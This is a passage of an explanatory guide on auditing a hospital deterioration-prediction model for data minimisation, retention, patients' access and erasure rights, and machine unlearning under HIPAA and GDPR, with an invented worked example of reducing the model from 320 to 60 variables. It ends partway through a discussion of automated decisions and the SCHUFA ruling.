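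In research, HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule applies to disclosures made under a waiver of patient authorisation, but not to those the patient has authorised in writing. Under a waiver, the hospital may rely on the review board's documents, if that is reasonable, to show that the request meets the rule. Until HHS issues guidance on what "minimum necessary" means, the HITECH Act also requires organisations to use a limited data set where practicable. A limited data set excludes names and record numbers, so an auditor can ask why the supplier needed them.

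#### The proposed exception for care coordination

HHS proposed another exception on 21 January 2021, according to its *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*. The law firm Fenwick describes it as a way to make it easier to share information for care coordination. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine still listed an exception for disclosures involving health plans among the changes HHS might make.

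The amended Privacy Rule followed in November. According to GAO, HHS says that the rule promotes the sharing of PHI for care coordination, but this does not establish that HHS adopted the exception. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports new provisions on disclosures to social services, but permission to disclose PHI does not by itself allow an organisation to disclose more than necessary. An organisation that relies on the exception should be able to point to it in the amended list of exceptions in section 164.502(b)(2). It cannot rely on the exception for anything it did before 19 January 2027, when the amendments take effect.

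The answer will make little difference to the deterioration model. HHS proposed the exception for coordinating the care of individual patients, and training on 300,000 past admissions does not fit that purpose. The supplier is also not a health plan.

### GDPR's limits on amount, time and design

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so the auditor needs a purpose specific enough to test the data against. If the purpose is to predict intensive care transfers within 24 hours, a clinician can explain why the model needs heart rate but not religion. The article also requires the data to be adequate, so a hospital might breach it by using too little data, for example if the model scores patients very poorly without oxygen saturation.

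Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data minimisation into a system's design. They must adopt suitable measures both when deciding how to process the data and while the system is running, though they may consider cost and the state of the art. By default, the system must process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who has access. The German hospital is the controller, so it can breach this duty by buying a model whose data feed it cannot narrow.

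The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), sets no fixed period. A controller may keep data longer if it uses them solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest and applies the safeguards in Article 89. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case Maximilian Schrems brought against Meta, that minimisation prevents a company from targeting advertising with all the personal data it has obtained, without any limit on time or distinction between types of data. Although the case concerned advertising, a supplier that keeps every field of a clinical feed for the same 12 months also makes no distinction between types of data.

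### Where the two limits differ

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor measures | PHI in each use, disclosure or request | All personal data processed for a purpose, including data in storage |
| Standard | Reasonable efforts | Necessary for the purpose |
| Who judges need | The organisation, under its own policies | The controller, which must be able to prove it |
| Maximum storage period | None | As long as the purpose requires |

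HIPAA lets a hospital reasonably rely on certain other people's assurance that a request is limited to the minimum necessary, including that of a professional at a business associate. A letter from the supplier may therefore be a defence for the US hospital group, though a weak one if the supplier requested every available field without explanation. The German hospital can use such a letter as evidence, but it is still responsible for showing that the data were necessary.

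HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to policies and similar documents, not to patient records, for which state laws often set minimum periods. The business associate agreement governs the supplier's copy, and any research waiver will include a plan for destroying identifiers. In Germany, the civil code requires providers to keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends. The hospital therefore keeps its charts, but this requirement gives the supplier no reason to keep copies.

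### Whether developers can know what they need

Developers often object that they cannot choose the variables beforehand, because they train a model to find out which ones predict the outcome. Some useful predictors are also surprising. For example, the time at which a doctor orders a blood test may reveal more about the doctor's concern than the result does.

This is a good argument for starting with more variables than the finished model will use, but not for keeping them all after the experiment. A developer can test many candidate variables on a limited number of records, in a restricted environment and for a fixed time, then build the product with those that help. The developer still needs a plausible reason for including each candidate. The ICO's AI guidance warns that finding out later that data are useful does not justify having collected them.

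Comparing the model with a simpler score helps to show how much the extra data add. Many hospitals already use the National Early Warning Score, which the UK's Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012. Nurses calculate it from seven items, such as pulse, temperature and whether the patient is receiving oxygen. If a model with 320 variables performs only slightly better, the supplier will find it hard to justify most of those variables.

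### Research on measuring minimisation

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measurable standard that auditors can use, under which data are necessary only if the system performs noticeably worse without them. In tests on systems that recommend films and places, using less data did not necessarily reduce the quality of the recommendations by much, but quality fell more for some users than for others. An auditor of a clinical model therefore needs results for groups of patients as well as the average.

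*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to the number of records. As a developer adds data, performance usually improves less and less. The method fits a curve to the results so far, predicts the gain from collecting more, and stops collection when this gain becomes too small.

*Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2021) describes a test for auditors who can only query a finished model, so it requires no training of new models. The auditor replaces one variable with the same value for every patient, for example a potassium level of 4.2, and counts how many predictions change. If hardly any do, the model does not need the real values. The method also helps the auditor divide a limited number of queries among the variables.

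Testing each variable separately can mislead the auditor. Creatinine and urea both measure kidney function, so a model may perform well without one of them but poorly without both. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that neither is needed. The test can also make an unnecessary variable look necessary. A model that relies on creatinine may perform badly when the auditor holds creatinine constant, even though a retrained model could use urea instead.

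An alternative to removing a variable is to make it less precise, so that a model might receive an age band rather than an exact age. *Data minimization for GDPR compliance in machine learning models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2021) reports doing this with little or no loss of accuracy.

No court has adopted predictive performance as the legal test of necessity, and the method does not specify how large a loss of performance is acceptable. A smaller dataset also does not always protect patients. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024), Ganesh, Tran and colleagues found that minimised data could remain vulnerable to re-identification and reconstruction, so the auditor still has to run the earlier tests for anonymity and memorisation.

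### Testing the variables, patients and feed

The auditor starts with the supplier's written reason for each variable, which should explain the variable's clinical connection to deterioration and name the person who approved it. "The model ranked it as important" is a poor reason, because another variable might have predicted deterioration equally well. Marital status or type of insurance needs an especially strong reason. If the German hospital has no reasons on file, that alone breaches the accountability principle.

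Comparing the fields in the live feed with those the model reads is quicker because it requires no retraining. Suppose the feed sends 410 fields and the supplier's code passes only 320 of them to the model. The other 90 may help to match a patient or page the right nurse. If they do neither, the hospitals are sending data that the system never uses, which supports findings under both laws.

Next, the supplier retrains the model with groups of related variables removed, such as all kidney tests, all medication data or the nursing notes. Grouping avoids the problem with creatinine and urea. The supplier should use the same training method and test patients each time, and repeat the training several times, because random variation between runs can be larger than the effect of removing variables.

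The supplier then trains on fewer patients. It might find that going from 50,000 to 100,000 admissions helps considerably, while going from 200,000 to 400,000 hardly changes the result. It should also try a shorter history, such as the last 24 hours of vital signs instead of 72, or diagnoses from the past two years instead of ten.

Leaving some patients' records out of the training data protects those patients, but a model trained on fewer records may memorise more about each one. If the supplier leaves records out, it should repeat the membership inference test on the new model.

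### An invented example: from 320 variables to 60

Suppose the supplier retrains the deterioration model with 60 of its 320 structured variables. The usual measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), called the AUC in the membership tests. Here it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not.

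The AUROC is 0.842 with 320 variables and 0.839 with 60. In 1,000 pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, the smaller model would rank about three fewer pairs correctly. This suggests that the other 260 variables are unnecessary, but the auditor needs to know how precise the comparison is.

The supplier tested both models on 40,000 admissions that it had kept out of training, including 2,000 in which the patient deteriorated. The 95% confidence interval for each AUROC extends about 0.011 either side of the estimate, so the two intervals overlap heavily. The auditor can conclude little from this overlap, because both models scored the same patients and tend to make the same mistakes. The supplier should instead calculate a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC. One way is to draw thousands of random samples of patients from the test set, with replacement, and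 calculate the difference on each sample.

Before seeing the results, the hospitals' clinicians decided they could accept a loss of up to 0.005. The interval for the difference runs from a gain of 0.0004 to a loss of 0.0064. Because this range includes losses both below and above the limit, the test is inconclusive about whether the smaller model is good enough.

To get a more precise answer, the supplier divides all 400,000 admissions into ten parts, keeping each patient's admissions together. It trains both models ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and tests them on the part left out. It must choose the 60 variables without looking at the test patients, or the smaller model will appear better than it is. The results are:

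| Patients | Number who deteriorated | AUROC, 320 variables | AUROC, 60 variables | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.002 to 0.004 |
| US hospital group | 15,000 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.002 to 0.004 |
| German hospital | 5,000 | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.000 to 0.004 |
| Patients on dialysis | 400 | 0.811 | 0.780 | 0.017 to 0.045 |

The overall loss is now almost certainly real but within the clinicians' limit. The same is true at each hospital. The loss for dialysis patients is far too large, so the auditor cannot yet call all 260 variables unnecessary. If restoring four variables about dialysis and fluid balance brings the loss for these patients within the limit, the supplier has no obvious reason to keep the other 256. The auditor should also ask for results by age, sex and major diagnosis, with the number of deteriorations in each group. A group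 with only 20 deteriorations will usually produce an interval too wide to support any conclusion.

AUROC also covers every alert threshold, whereas the hospitals use only one. In the original test set, at a threshold that produced the same number of alerts, the larger model caught 1,240 of the 2,000 patients and the smaller one caught 1,228. The larger model caught 66 patients that the smaller one missed, and the smaller one caught 54 that the larger one missed. The smaller model therefore caught 12 fewer patients, but the true difference could plausibly be from 33 fewer to 9 more. Clinicians may find these figures easier to judge than a loss of 0.003 in AUROC.

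Neither law sets how much performance a model may lose by using fewer variables, so the auditor should check that clinicians set this limit before seeing the results and explained their choice. A supplier could argue that even one missed emergency makes the extra variables necessary. That concern is serious in a hospital, but if every tiny improvement counted, a developer could demand almost unlimited data. If the smaller model meets the clinicians' limit and the supplier keeps collecting the other 256 variables without a new reason, the auditor can report a finding under section 164.502(b) for the American data and Article 5(1)(c) for the German data.

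### How long to keep the live data

The supplier needs a separate reason for each use of its 12-month data store. The model predicts events within 24 hours, so the hospital soon knows whether a score was right. A monthly accuracy check might therefore need only two months of data. Looking for seasonal changes, such as a winter rise in influenza, could justify keeping a full year of data, but probably not every field and free-text note. The supplier could keep the scores and outcomes for 12 months and delete the inputs much sooner.

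To check deletion, the auditor chooses 20 admissions whose records should have been deleted and searches for them in the main store, feature caches, logs and test systems. The auditor should also ask about restored backups, because a record deleted in May may return if the supplier restores an April backup in June. A careful supplier keeps a list of deleted record numbers and repeats the deletions after each restoration.

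### Ethnicity and disability data

Minimisation can conflict with testing for bias. A supplier may find that the deterioration model does not need ethnicity data to make predictions, but nobody can check whether the model works equally well for different ethnic groups without that data. Removing ethnicity from the inputs also does not remove bias. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen levels in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. A deterioration model that uses these readings could underestimate the risk to Black patients even without ethnicity data.

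Treating bias testing as a separate purpose with its own small dataset solves this problem. The test needs each patient's score, outcome and group, not all 320 variables. HIPAA treats ethnicity in a patient's record like any other PHI, and the US hospital group can use it to assess the quality of its care. The minimum necessary rule still applies, so the group should keep ethnicity out of the live feed if the model does not use it.

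Under GDPR, ethnicity and disability usually fall into the specially protected categories, so testing requires an exception under Article 9. The EU's AI Act provides one route. Its original Article 10(5) allowed providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that deploy AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. The European Commission had proposed relaxing the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the legislators kept the stricter wording. The conditions include that:

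- other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias
- the organisation restricts reuse and protects the data, for example by pseudonymising them
- it controls and records who has access
- it does not send the data to other parties or give them access
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
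- its records explain why it needed these data and could not use others

The permission does not replace the legal basis under Article 6 of GDPR, and it does not allow the supplier to add ethnicity to the model's inputs to improve accuracy. Because other parties may not be given access to the data, the safest approach is for the German hospital to run the test on its own servers and send the supplier only the results for each group. An outside auditor can watch the test and check the code without taking a copy of the data.

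Testing a small group may still require many records. Suppose the model catches about 60% of the group's deteriorating patients. To estimate that share to within five percentage points, the auditor needs around 369 patients from the group who deteriorated. If the group makes up 4% of admissions and 5% of its patients deteriorate, the hospital would have to check ethnicity in about 184,500 admissions to find that many. The German hospital supplied only 100,000, and German hospitals do not routinely record ethnicity. The hospital could ask patients to volunteer their ethnicity for a specific study, or first test for bias by disability, since its records already contain many of the relevant diagnoses.

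## Patients' rights to access, correct, erase and object

HIPAA and GDPR both let patients see their records and ask for corrections. GDPR also lets them ask for erasure and object to some uses of their data, which can include training a model. HIPAA gives no general right to erasure or objection. An auditor learns a lot from how a hospital handles these requests, because the hospital must be able to find all of a patient's data to answer them properly.

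### Access under HIPAA

Section 164.524 of the Privacy Rule lets patients inspect and copy the PHI in their designated record set. This set contains the hospital's medical and billing records and any other records the hospital uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. It includes records that a business associate keeps for the hospital. Psychotherapy notes and information compiled for legal proceedings are exempt.

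A model's score belongs to the designated record set if the hospital uses such scores to make decisions about patients. According to HHS's guidance on access, a record can qualify even if the hospital never used it in a decision about the person requesting it. The deterioration scores therefore qualify, including low scores that never led to a page. They qualify even if they exist only in the supplier's logs, so the hospital needs a way to get them from the supplier.

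Scores from a silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians never see the results, fall outside HIPAA's designated record set because nobody uses them to make decisions about patients. The training file is normally outside the set too. A patient could argue that the file belongs in the set because it affects decisions about every later patient through the model, but HHS has not adopted this reading. Adopting it would make little practical difference, since a hospital that holds the same information in several places has to provide it only once.

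### The amended Privacy Rule

The amended Privacy Rule that HHS published on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848) changes how long hospitals have to answer access requests. They currently have 30 days, which they can extend once by another 30. Pennic reports that the new rule requires them to answer as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, with one extension of up to 30 calendar days. To use the extension, a hospital must write to the patient within the first 15 days, giving its reasons and a completion date. If another law sets a shorter limit, the hospital must meet that one.

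The rule also covers transfers to health apps. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) explains that patients may receive their electronic records through such an app if the hospital can produce them in that form and format. The app must mainly serve the patient, so a product that acts for a hospital does not qualify, even if the same company also makes apps for patients. Kristen Valdes, who runs a health data company, welcomed the change and described using more than 40 patient portals to manage the care of a daughter with a rare disease.

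HIPAA Path lists several further changes. Its article carries a notice that the publisher used AI to write it, so an auditor should check these details against the official text:

- Patients may direct the hospital to send an electronic copy from its electronic health record to another person or organisation.
- Hospitals may not impose unreasonable identity checks, such as demanding a notarised request or a visit in person.
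- Downloads from a portal and transfers to a health app must be free. For copies that staff prepare by hand, hospitals may charge only certain costs, such as copying labour and postage.
- Hospitals must publish an estimated fee schedule online and display it where they provide care.

The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and hospitals must comply by 19 July 2027, as Gayed reports. Some checklists give slightly earlier dates, probably because they don't move deadlines that fall on a holiday or weekend to the next working day. Sixty days from publication is 18 January, a federal holiday, and 180 days from 19 January is 18 July, a Sunday.

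The 30-day limit applies until 19 July 2027. It is less clear which limit applies to a request that arrives on 10 July and is still open on the 19th. The hospital can reasonably argue that the 30-day limit applies, but it can avoid the dispute by answering within 15 days.

HIPAA Path reports that a hospital may have until 18 January 2028 to update an existing business associate agreement, or until the parties renew or change it on or after 19 July 2027, whichever comes first. The extra time does not apply to answering patients. If the supplier takes the full 20 days its contract allows to retrieve scores, the US hospital group will miss the new deadline.

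### Corrections, disclosures and restrictions under HIPAA

Section 164.526 lets patients ask a hospital to amend information in the designated record set. The hospital has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. It may refuse if the information is accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it and is still available to correct it. A patient who disagrees with a refusal can add a written statement to the record.

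To amend a record, the hospital marks the affected entry and attaches or links the correction, normally without deleting anything. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform others, including business associates, who have the information and may rely on it to the patient's detriment. Suppose a nurse types a potassium result as 7.1 instead of 4.1. If the hospital corrects the chart but not the live feed, the model may keep scoring the patient with the wrong value. The auditor should check that the correction reaches the supplier and produces a new score.

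Errors in a score are harder to identify because the score is an estimate of risk. A high score can be correct even if the patient goes home healthy. But if the model used another patient's blood test, the score is wrong and the hospital should amend the record.

Under section 164.528, patients can ask for a list of disclosures of their PHI over the previous six years. The hospital again has 60 days to respond, with a possible 30-day extension. The list leaves out many disclosures, including those the patient authorised and those for treatment, payment and health care operations, so it will not normally include disclosures through the live feed. It does include research disclosures made under a waiver, but if a study covered at least 50 people, the hospital may describe the study and the recipient without confirming that it sent the patient's record.

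The US hospital group sent the supplier structured data under a waiver, so patients who ask for a list of disclosures should learn about the study. The group also sent nursing notes that the waiver did not cover. Disclosures that break the Privacy Rule also belong on the list, but the group can't use the shorter form for them because it is only for research disclosures that comply with the rule. If the group's lists mention the study but not the notes, the auditor has a second finding about the same export.

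Section 164.522 lets patients ask a hospital to restrict its use of their PHI for treatment, payment or operations. The hospital can usually refuse, but it must agree to keep information about care from a health plan if the patient, or someone other than the plan, has paid for that care in full and no law requires the disclosure. A patient could ask the US hospital group not to run the deterioration model on their data, and the group could decline. If it agrees, it must honor the restriction except in emergencies, and the auditor should check that the patient's data no longer reaches the model.

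None of these provisions lets patients demand erasure or keep their records out of a training set. Patients who authorised research can revoke that authorisation for future use, but this doesn't help those whose records a board released under a waiver, because they never gave an authorisation.

### Access and correction under GDPR

GDPR gives a controller one month to respond to a patient's request for access, correction or erasure, or to an objection. The controller can take two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests, but it must tell the patient why within the first month.

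Article 15 is wider than HIPAA's right of access because it does not depend on how the hospital uses a record. A patient can get a copy of any personal data the controller processes about them, including data in a training set or the results of a silent trial. The controller must also say why it processes the data, where it got them and how long it will keep them. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case against the Austrian postal service that people can generally ask for the names of recipients, not just a category such as "service providers". A German patient can therefore find out which American company received the record.

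Later that year, the court ruled in the case of a German dental patient who wanted his records for a possible malpractice claim. It held that he was entitled to a free first copy and did not have to give a reason. An auditor should report it if the German hospital charges for first copies or asks patients why they want them.

Article 16 lets patients have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 19 requires the controller to tell recipients of the data about a correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The ICO's AI guidance, written for UK law, treats a prediction as accurate if it is presented as a prediction rather than as a fact. This is sensible for the deterioration score if it is labelled "estimated risk" in the chart and not "deteriorating".

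### Erasure and objection

Patients can demand erasure under Article 17 only on certain grounds. For a clinical model, the most likely grounds are that the controller no longer needs the data, the patient has withdrawn the consent the controller relied on, the patient has successfully objected to the processing, or the processing was unlawful.

Article 17(3) lists exceptions to the right to erasure. A hospital can keep a chart while the law requires it to, which in Germany usually means ten years after treatment. Another exception covers processing necessary for public health, including some health care under professional secrecy. The research exception applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one of 100,000 admissions rarely does that, so a controller needs a specific reason, such as preserving the data behind a published result.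 A thousand erasure requests from patients with the same disease would be a more serious problem for the research.

Article 21 of the GDPR lets patients object for reasons relating to their particular situation if the controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task. The controller must then stop processing the data unless it needs them for legal claims or has compelling grounds that override the patient's interests. A supplier that relies on legitimate interest to train a model will struggle to show a compelling need for one person's record. The right does not apply if the hospital relies on its treatment contract, so a German patient's right to object to live scoring may depend on whether the hospital is public or private.

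A separate rule for research lets patients object unless the research is necessary for a task carried out in the public interest. National law may narrow this right further. In Germany, section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act limits the rights to access, correct and object where they would seriously impair research, but it does not limit the right to erasure.

#### Records without names

Suppliers sometimes refuse requests because they have removed the names from their data. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not collect or keep extra information just to identify people who make requests. If the controller can show that it cannot identify the patient, the rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply unless the patient supplies enough information to be identified.

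The German hospital cannot use this provision while it holds the key to the codes. Even if it destroyed the key, the woman with the rare metabolic disease could give the dates and lengths of her three stays, and the hospital could use them to find her record. The auditor should check that staff invite patients to send such details before refusing a request.

#### The proposal on refusing requests

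A controller can already charge for or refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would extend this to access requests by people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would also lower the standard of proof, requiring only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive.

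The proposal could affect patients such as the one who wanted his dental records for a malpractice claim. It would allow a hospital to refuse a request only if the patient is abusing the right of access, not merely because the patient has another motive, but a hospital facing a lawsuit has an incentive to treat such a motive as abuse. The proposal is not law, so a refusal that relies on it today supports an audit finding.

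### What erasure can mean for a trained model

Deleting a patient's record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. A supplier can deal with this in several ways, and a promise to "erase your data from our AI" could refer to any of them.

The simplest way to handle an erasure request is to delete the patient's record from the training data and leave it out of the next training run. The current model stays in use until then, along with anything it has memorised from the record. A supplier that retrains every three months can reasonably argue for waiting. A supplier with no date for the next run is in effect refusing to change the model.

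The supplier can instead retrain the model without the record. This removes the record's influence completely, provided that training does not start from the old parameters and the data contains no other copy. For a model trained on structured records, retraining often takes little computing power. But the new model may behave slightly differently, so the supplier must validate it and check the alert threshold before a hospital relies on it.

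#### Splitting the training data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to reduce the retraining needed to erase data from a model. The developer splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To erase a patient's record, the developer retrains only the model trained on the group containing it. The developer can also save each model at several points during training and restart from the last version saved before training used that record.

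Suppose the supplier splits its patients into 20 equal groups, keeping each patient's admissions together. One erasure request then takes about 5% of the work of full retraining. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If *r* patients in random groups ask for erasure at once, the expected number of models to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^*r*)

If a model's training data is split at random into 20 equal shards, and a separate model is trained on each, ten erasure requests would require retraining about 8 of the 20 models. Sixty requests would require retraining about 19, which is almost full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues, who proposed this method, found that it was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.4 times as fast on a large image dataset.

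Each model also learns from fewer patients. If the whole dataset includes 40 people with a rare disease, each group has about two of them, and the combined system may predict poorly for such patients. The supplier has to choose this design before training and cannot add it to a model already in clinical use.

#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the parameters of the existing model to undo what it learned from a record. One method trains the model briefly in the opposite direction on that record, making its error larger, and then trains it again on some of the remaining data to repair any damage. The aim is a model that nobody can tell apart from one trained without the record. Researchers often express this with a formula similar to the one for differential privacy. For every set of possible models *O*,

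Pr[unlearned model ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ *O*] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. For some simple models, such as certain forms of logistic regression, researchers can prove that a method meets this standard. For large neural networks they usually have to rely on tests.

### Whether approximate unlearning works

Jamie Hayes and colleagues reported in 2024 that common evaluations overstated the privacy that machine unlearning provides. When they tailored a membership inference test to each record, they found that much more information remained than a general test had shown. Some methods also protected certain records but reduced the privacy of others.

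Erasing data from language models is also difficult. In the MUSE benchmark, Weijia Shi and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods of making models forget news articles or books. Most methods at least partly stopped a model from repeating the text, but only one avoided serious leakage in a test of whether the text had been in the training data. The methods also tended to make the models less useful and worked poorly when requests were repeated. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues stored models that had undergone unlearning with less precise parameters, a common way to save memory. With methods designed to preserve usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before this step and 83% after it. A supplier should therefore test the exact version that it installs in the hospital.

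These experiments mostly used text and everyday images, so the percentages may not apply to a model of hospital admissions. Testing each record is probably still important, because membership tests on clinical models have also found a few highly exposed patients even when the average risk was low.

#### Checking one patient

To check approximate unlearning on one patient, the auditor needs several unlearned models and several models trained without that patient. In the earlier membership inference example, models trained on one woman's record averaged 3.0 on the confidence scale and models trained without it averaged 1.0, which gave the attack an AUC of 96%. The table shows three possible averages after unlearning, with the same standard deviation of 0.8.

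| Average after unlearning | AUC against models trained without her | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | No trace by this test |
| 1.6 | 70% | Some memorisation remains |
| −0.5 | 91% | Unusually low confidence reveals the erasure |

Making the model as wrong as possible about the patient leaves a different trace. The last row matters because a supplier may think it should do this. An outsider who can query the model before and after unlearning has an even easier task, because the change in output can reveal which record the supplier removed, as Min Chen and colleagues showed in 2021. The supplier should therefore withdraw old versions of the model.

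Removing some patients' records from the training data can also put other patients' privacy at risk. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2022) removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference, retrained the model and found that other records, which had seemed safe, became vulnerable. After a large batch of erasures, the auditor should repeat the membership inference test on the remaining patients' records.

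No test of the finished model can prove that the supplier retrained it. Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that training on different datasets can lead to practically the same parameters, so the parameters alone do not show which data the developer used. The auditor should ask for the training code, the list of records used in the run and logs that the engineers could not edit. Watching the supplier retrain the model is better still.

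### Whether the law requires changing the model

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data, so rights of access, correction and erasure cannot apply to the model itself. They can still apply to the system's inputs and outputs. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion is hard to reconcile with this position, because it requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model is anonymous. If a model contains personal data, GDPR applies to it, including the patient's rights.

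France's CNIL tried to set practical limits in recommendations it published in 2025. If a model contains personal data, its developer may have to retrain it, and can do so periodically to handle several requests together. But the CNIL accepts that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request. The developer may then be able to filter the model's output instead. Filtering is workable for a chatbot that repeats someone's address, but it does much less for a model that predicts patient deterioration, because a filter cannot hide unusual confidence in a score without changing the score.

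The weak point in the CNIL's approach is that Article 17 contains no general exception for expensive erasure. A developer who cites cost as a reason not to erase data has to find support elsewhere in the law, and a court may reject the argument. However, the right to erasure covers only data about the person making the request. A patient has a weak claim to have a model retrained if repeated tests show no sign of their record in it, even if the model has memorised someone else's.

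For the original deterioration model, the 40 exposed German patients have the strongest claims. The hospital cannot show an Article 9 exception for sending their records, so the patients can argue that the processing was unlawful. The supplier trained 200 copies of the model for the membership test, so it would find it difficult to argue that one more training run would cost too much.

HIPAA gives the exposed American patients no such right. Other US law can affect a model, but through action by a regulator rather than a patient's request. In 2022, for example, the Federal Trade Commission required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built with data it had unlawfully collected from children.

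### Filing trial requests

An auditor can calculate response times for every request in a hospital's log, but the log will not contain requests that staff failed to recognise. Trial requests can reveal such failures. The auditor recruits a few former patients who agree in writing to take part, and asks one senior manager at each hospital to keep the exercise secret from the staff who will handle the requests.

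Before filing anything, the auditor uses the data map to list every store that holds data about each volunteer, so that the reply can be checked against the list. The volunteers then send their requests by different routes, such as a portal message, a letter and an email to the ward. A US hospital may require requests in writing if it tells patients this. GDPR requires no particular form, so a German patient can ask in plain words without mentioning the regulation.

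Suppose the US hospital group receives requests for access and correction on 1 August 2027, and the German hospital receives requests for access, correction and erasure on the same day. The deadlines are:

| Request | HIPAA | With extension | GDPR | With extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 16 August | 15 September | 1 September | 1 November |
| Correction | 30 September | 30 October | 1 September | 1 November |
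| Erasure | No general right | – | 1 September | 1 November |

The US group would have had until 31 August to provide access under the present 30-day rule, so an auditor using an outdated checklist would pass a reply that was two weeks late. The German hospital's extended deadline moves to the next working day if 1 November is a public holiday in its state.

The auditor follows each request through all the stores on the map. For one American patient asking for access and one German patient asking for erasure, the expected results might be:

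| Store | Access, US patient | Erasure, German patient |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | Provide a copy | Keep while the law requires it |
| Export, training and validation files | Normally outside the designated record set | Delete, unless an exception applies |
| Notebooks and annotation files | Normally outside the set | Delete, unless an exception applies |
| Scoring logs | Provide scores used in care | Delete the supplier's copy once care no longer needs it |
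| 12-month store | Provide any care records held nowhere else | Delete |
| Model file | Normally outside the set | Test for traces, then decide whether to retrain |
| Backups | Search if they hold the only copy | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion after any restoration |

Suppose the American volunteer receives a complete chart on 12 August but no scores, because the records office did not know that the supplier had any. The reply was on time, but the auditor can still report a finding under section 164.524 because the scores are part of the designated record set.

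The German volunteer is the woman with the rare metabolic disease. On 27 August the hospital writes that it has kept her chart, as the law requires, and that the supplier has erased everything else. On 2 September the auditor finds records of her admissions in an engineer's notebook and in the 12-month store. The supplier has removed her from the next training run but has not retrained the model in use on the wards or set a date to do so. The two remaining copies support a finding under Article 17 unless the hospital can point to an exception. A separate finding against the controller is needed for the model's training, because the membership test has shown that her record affects the model and nobody has recorded a reason for leaving it in use.

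## Notice, explanation and human review of model-assisted decisions

The woman with the rare metabolic disease could ask a supplier to erase her records only because she knew it had them. Most patients would learn this from a privacy notice, if at all. The auditor therefore checks what the hospitals told patients about the model, and then whether a person or the software decides what happens after an alert. GDPR has rules on both. HIPAA requires a notice but has no rule on automated decisions, so most US duties in this area come from other laws.

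### What a GDPR notice must contain

Article 13 requires the controller to give notice when it collects data from the patient, including readings from a bedside monitor. The notice must state the purposes and legal basis, the recipients or kinds of recipient, any transfer outside the EU, the storage period and the patient's rights. Article 14 covers data from other sources and data that the controller generates itself, which would include the deterioration scores. It requires a similar notice, normally within a month.

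A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must tell patients before it starts. This is hard for a hospital with 100,000 past admissions, because a 2023 poster does not reach a patient who went home in 2019. Article 14 exempts a controller if informing people would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, as long as it protects them in other ways, such as publishing the information. Article 13 has no such exception, though the Digital Omnibus proposal would add one for research. A supplier that trains on records it received from a hospital might therefore qualify for an exception that the hospital cannot use.

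The auditor compares the notice in force on each date with the data map. Suppose the German hospital told patients in its 2023 notice that it shared data with "service providers who support your treatment". This may be enough to describe the recipients, because a notice, unlike a reply to an access request, can name categories of recipients. But if the notice omits training, the transfer to the United States or the 12-month store, each omission supports a finding under Article 13.

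### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the EU Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA, sets out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

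SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision about the applicant, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

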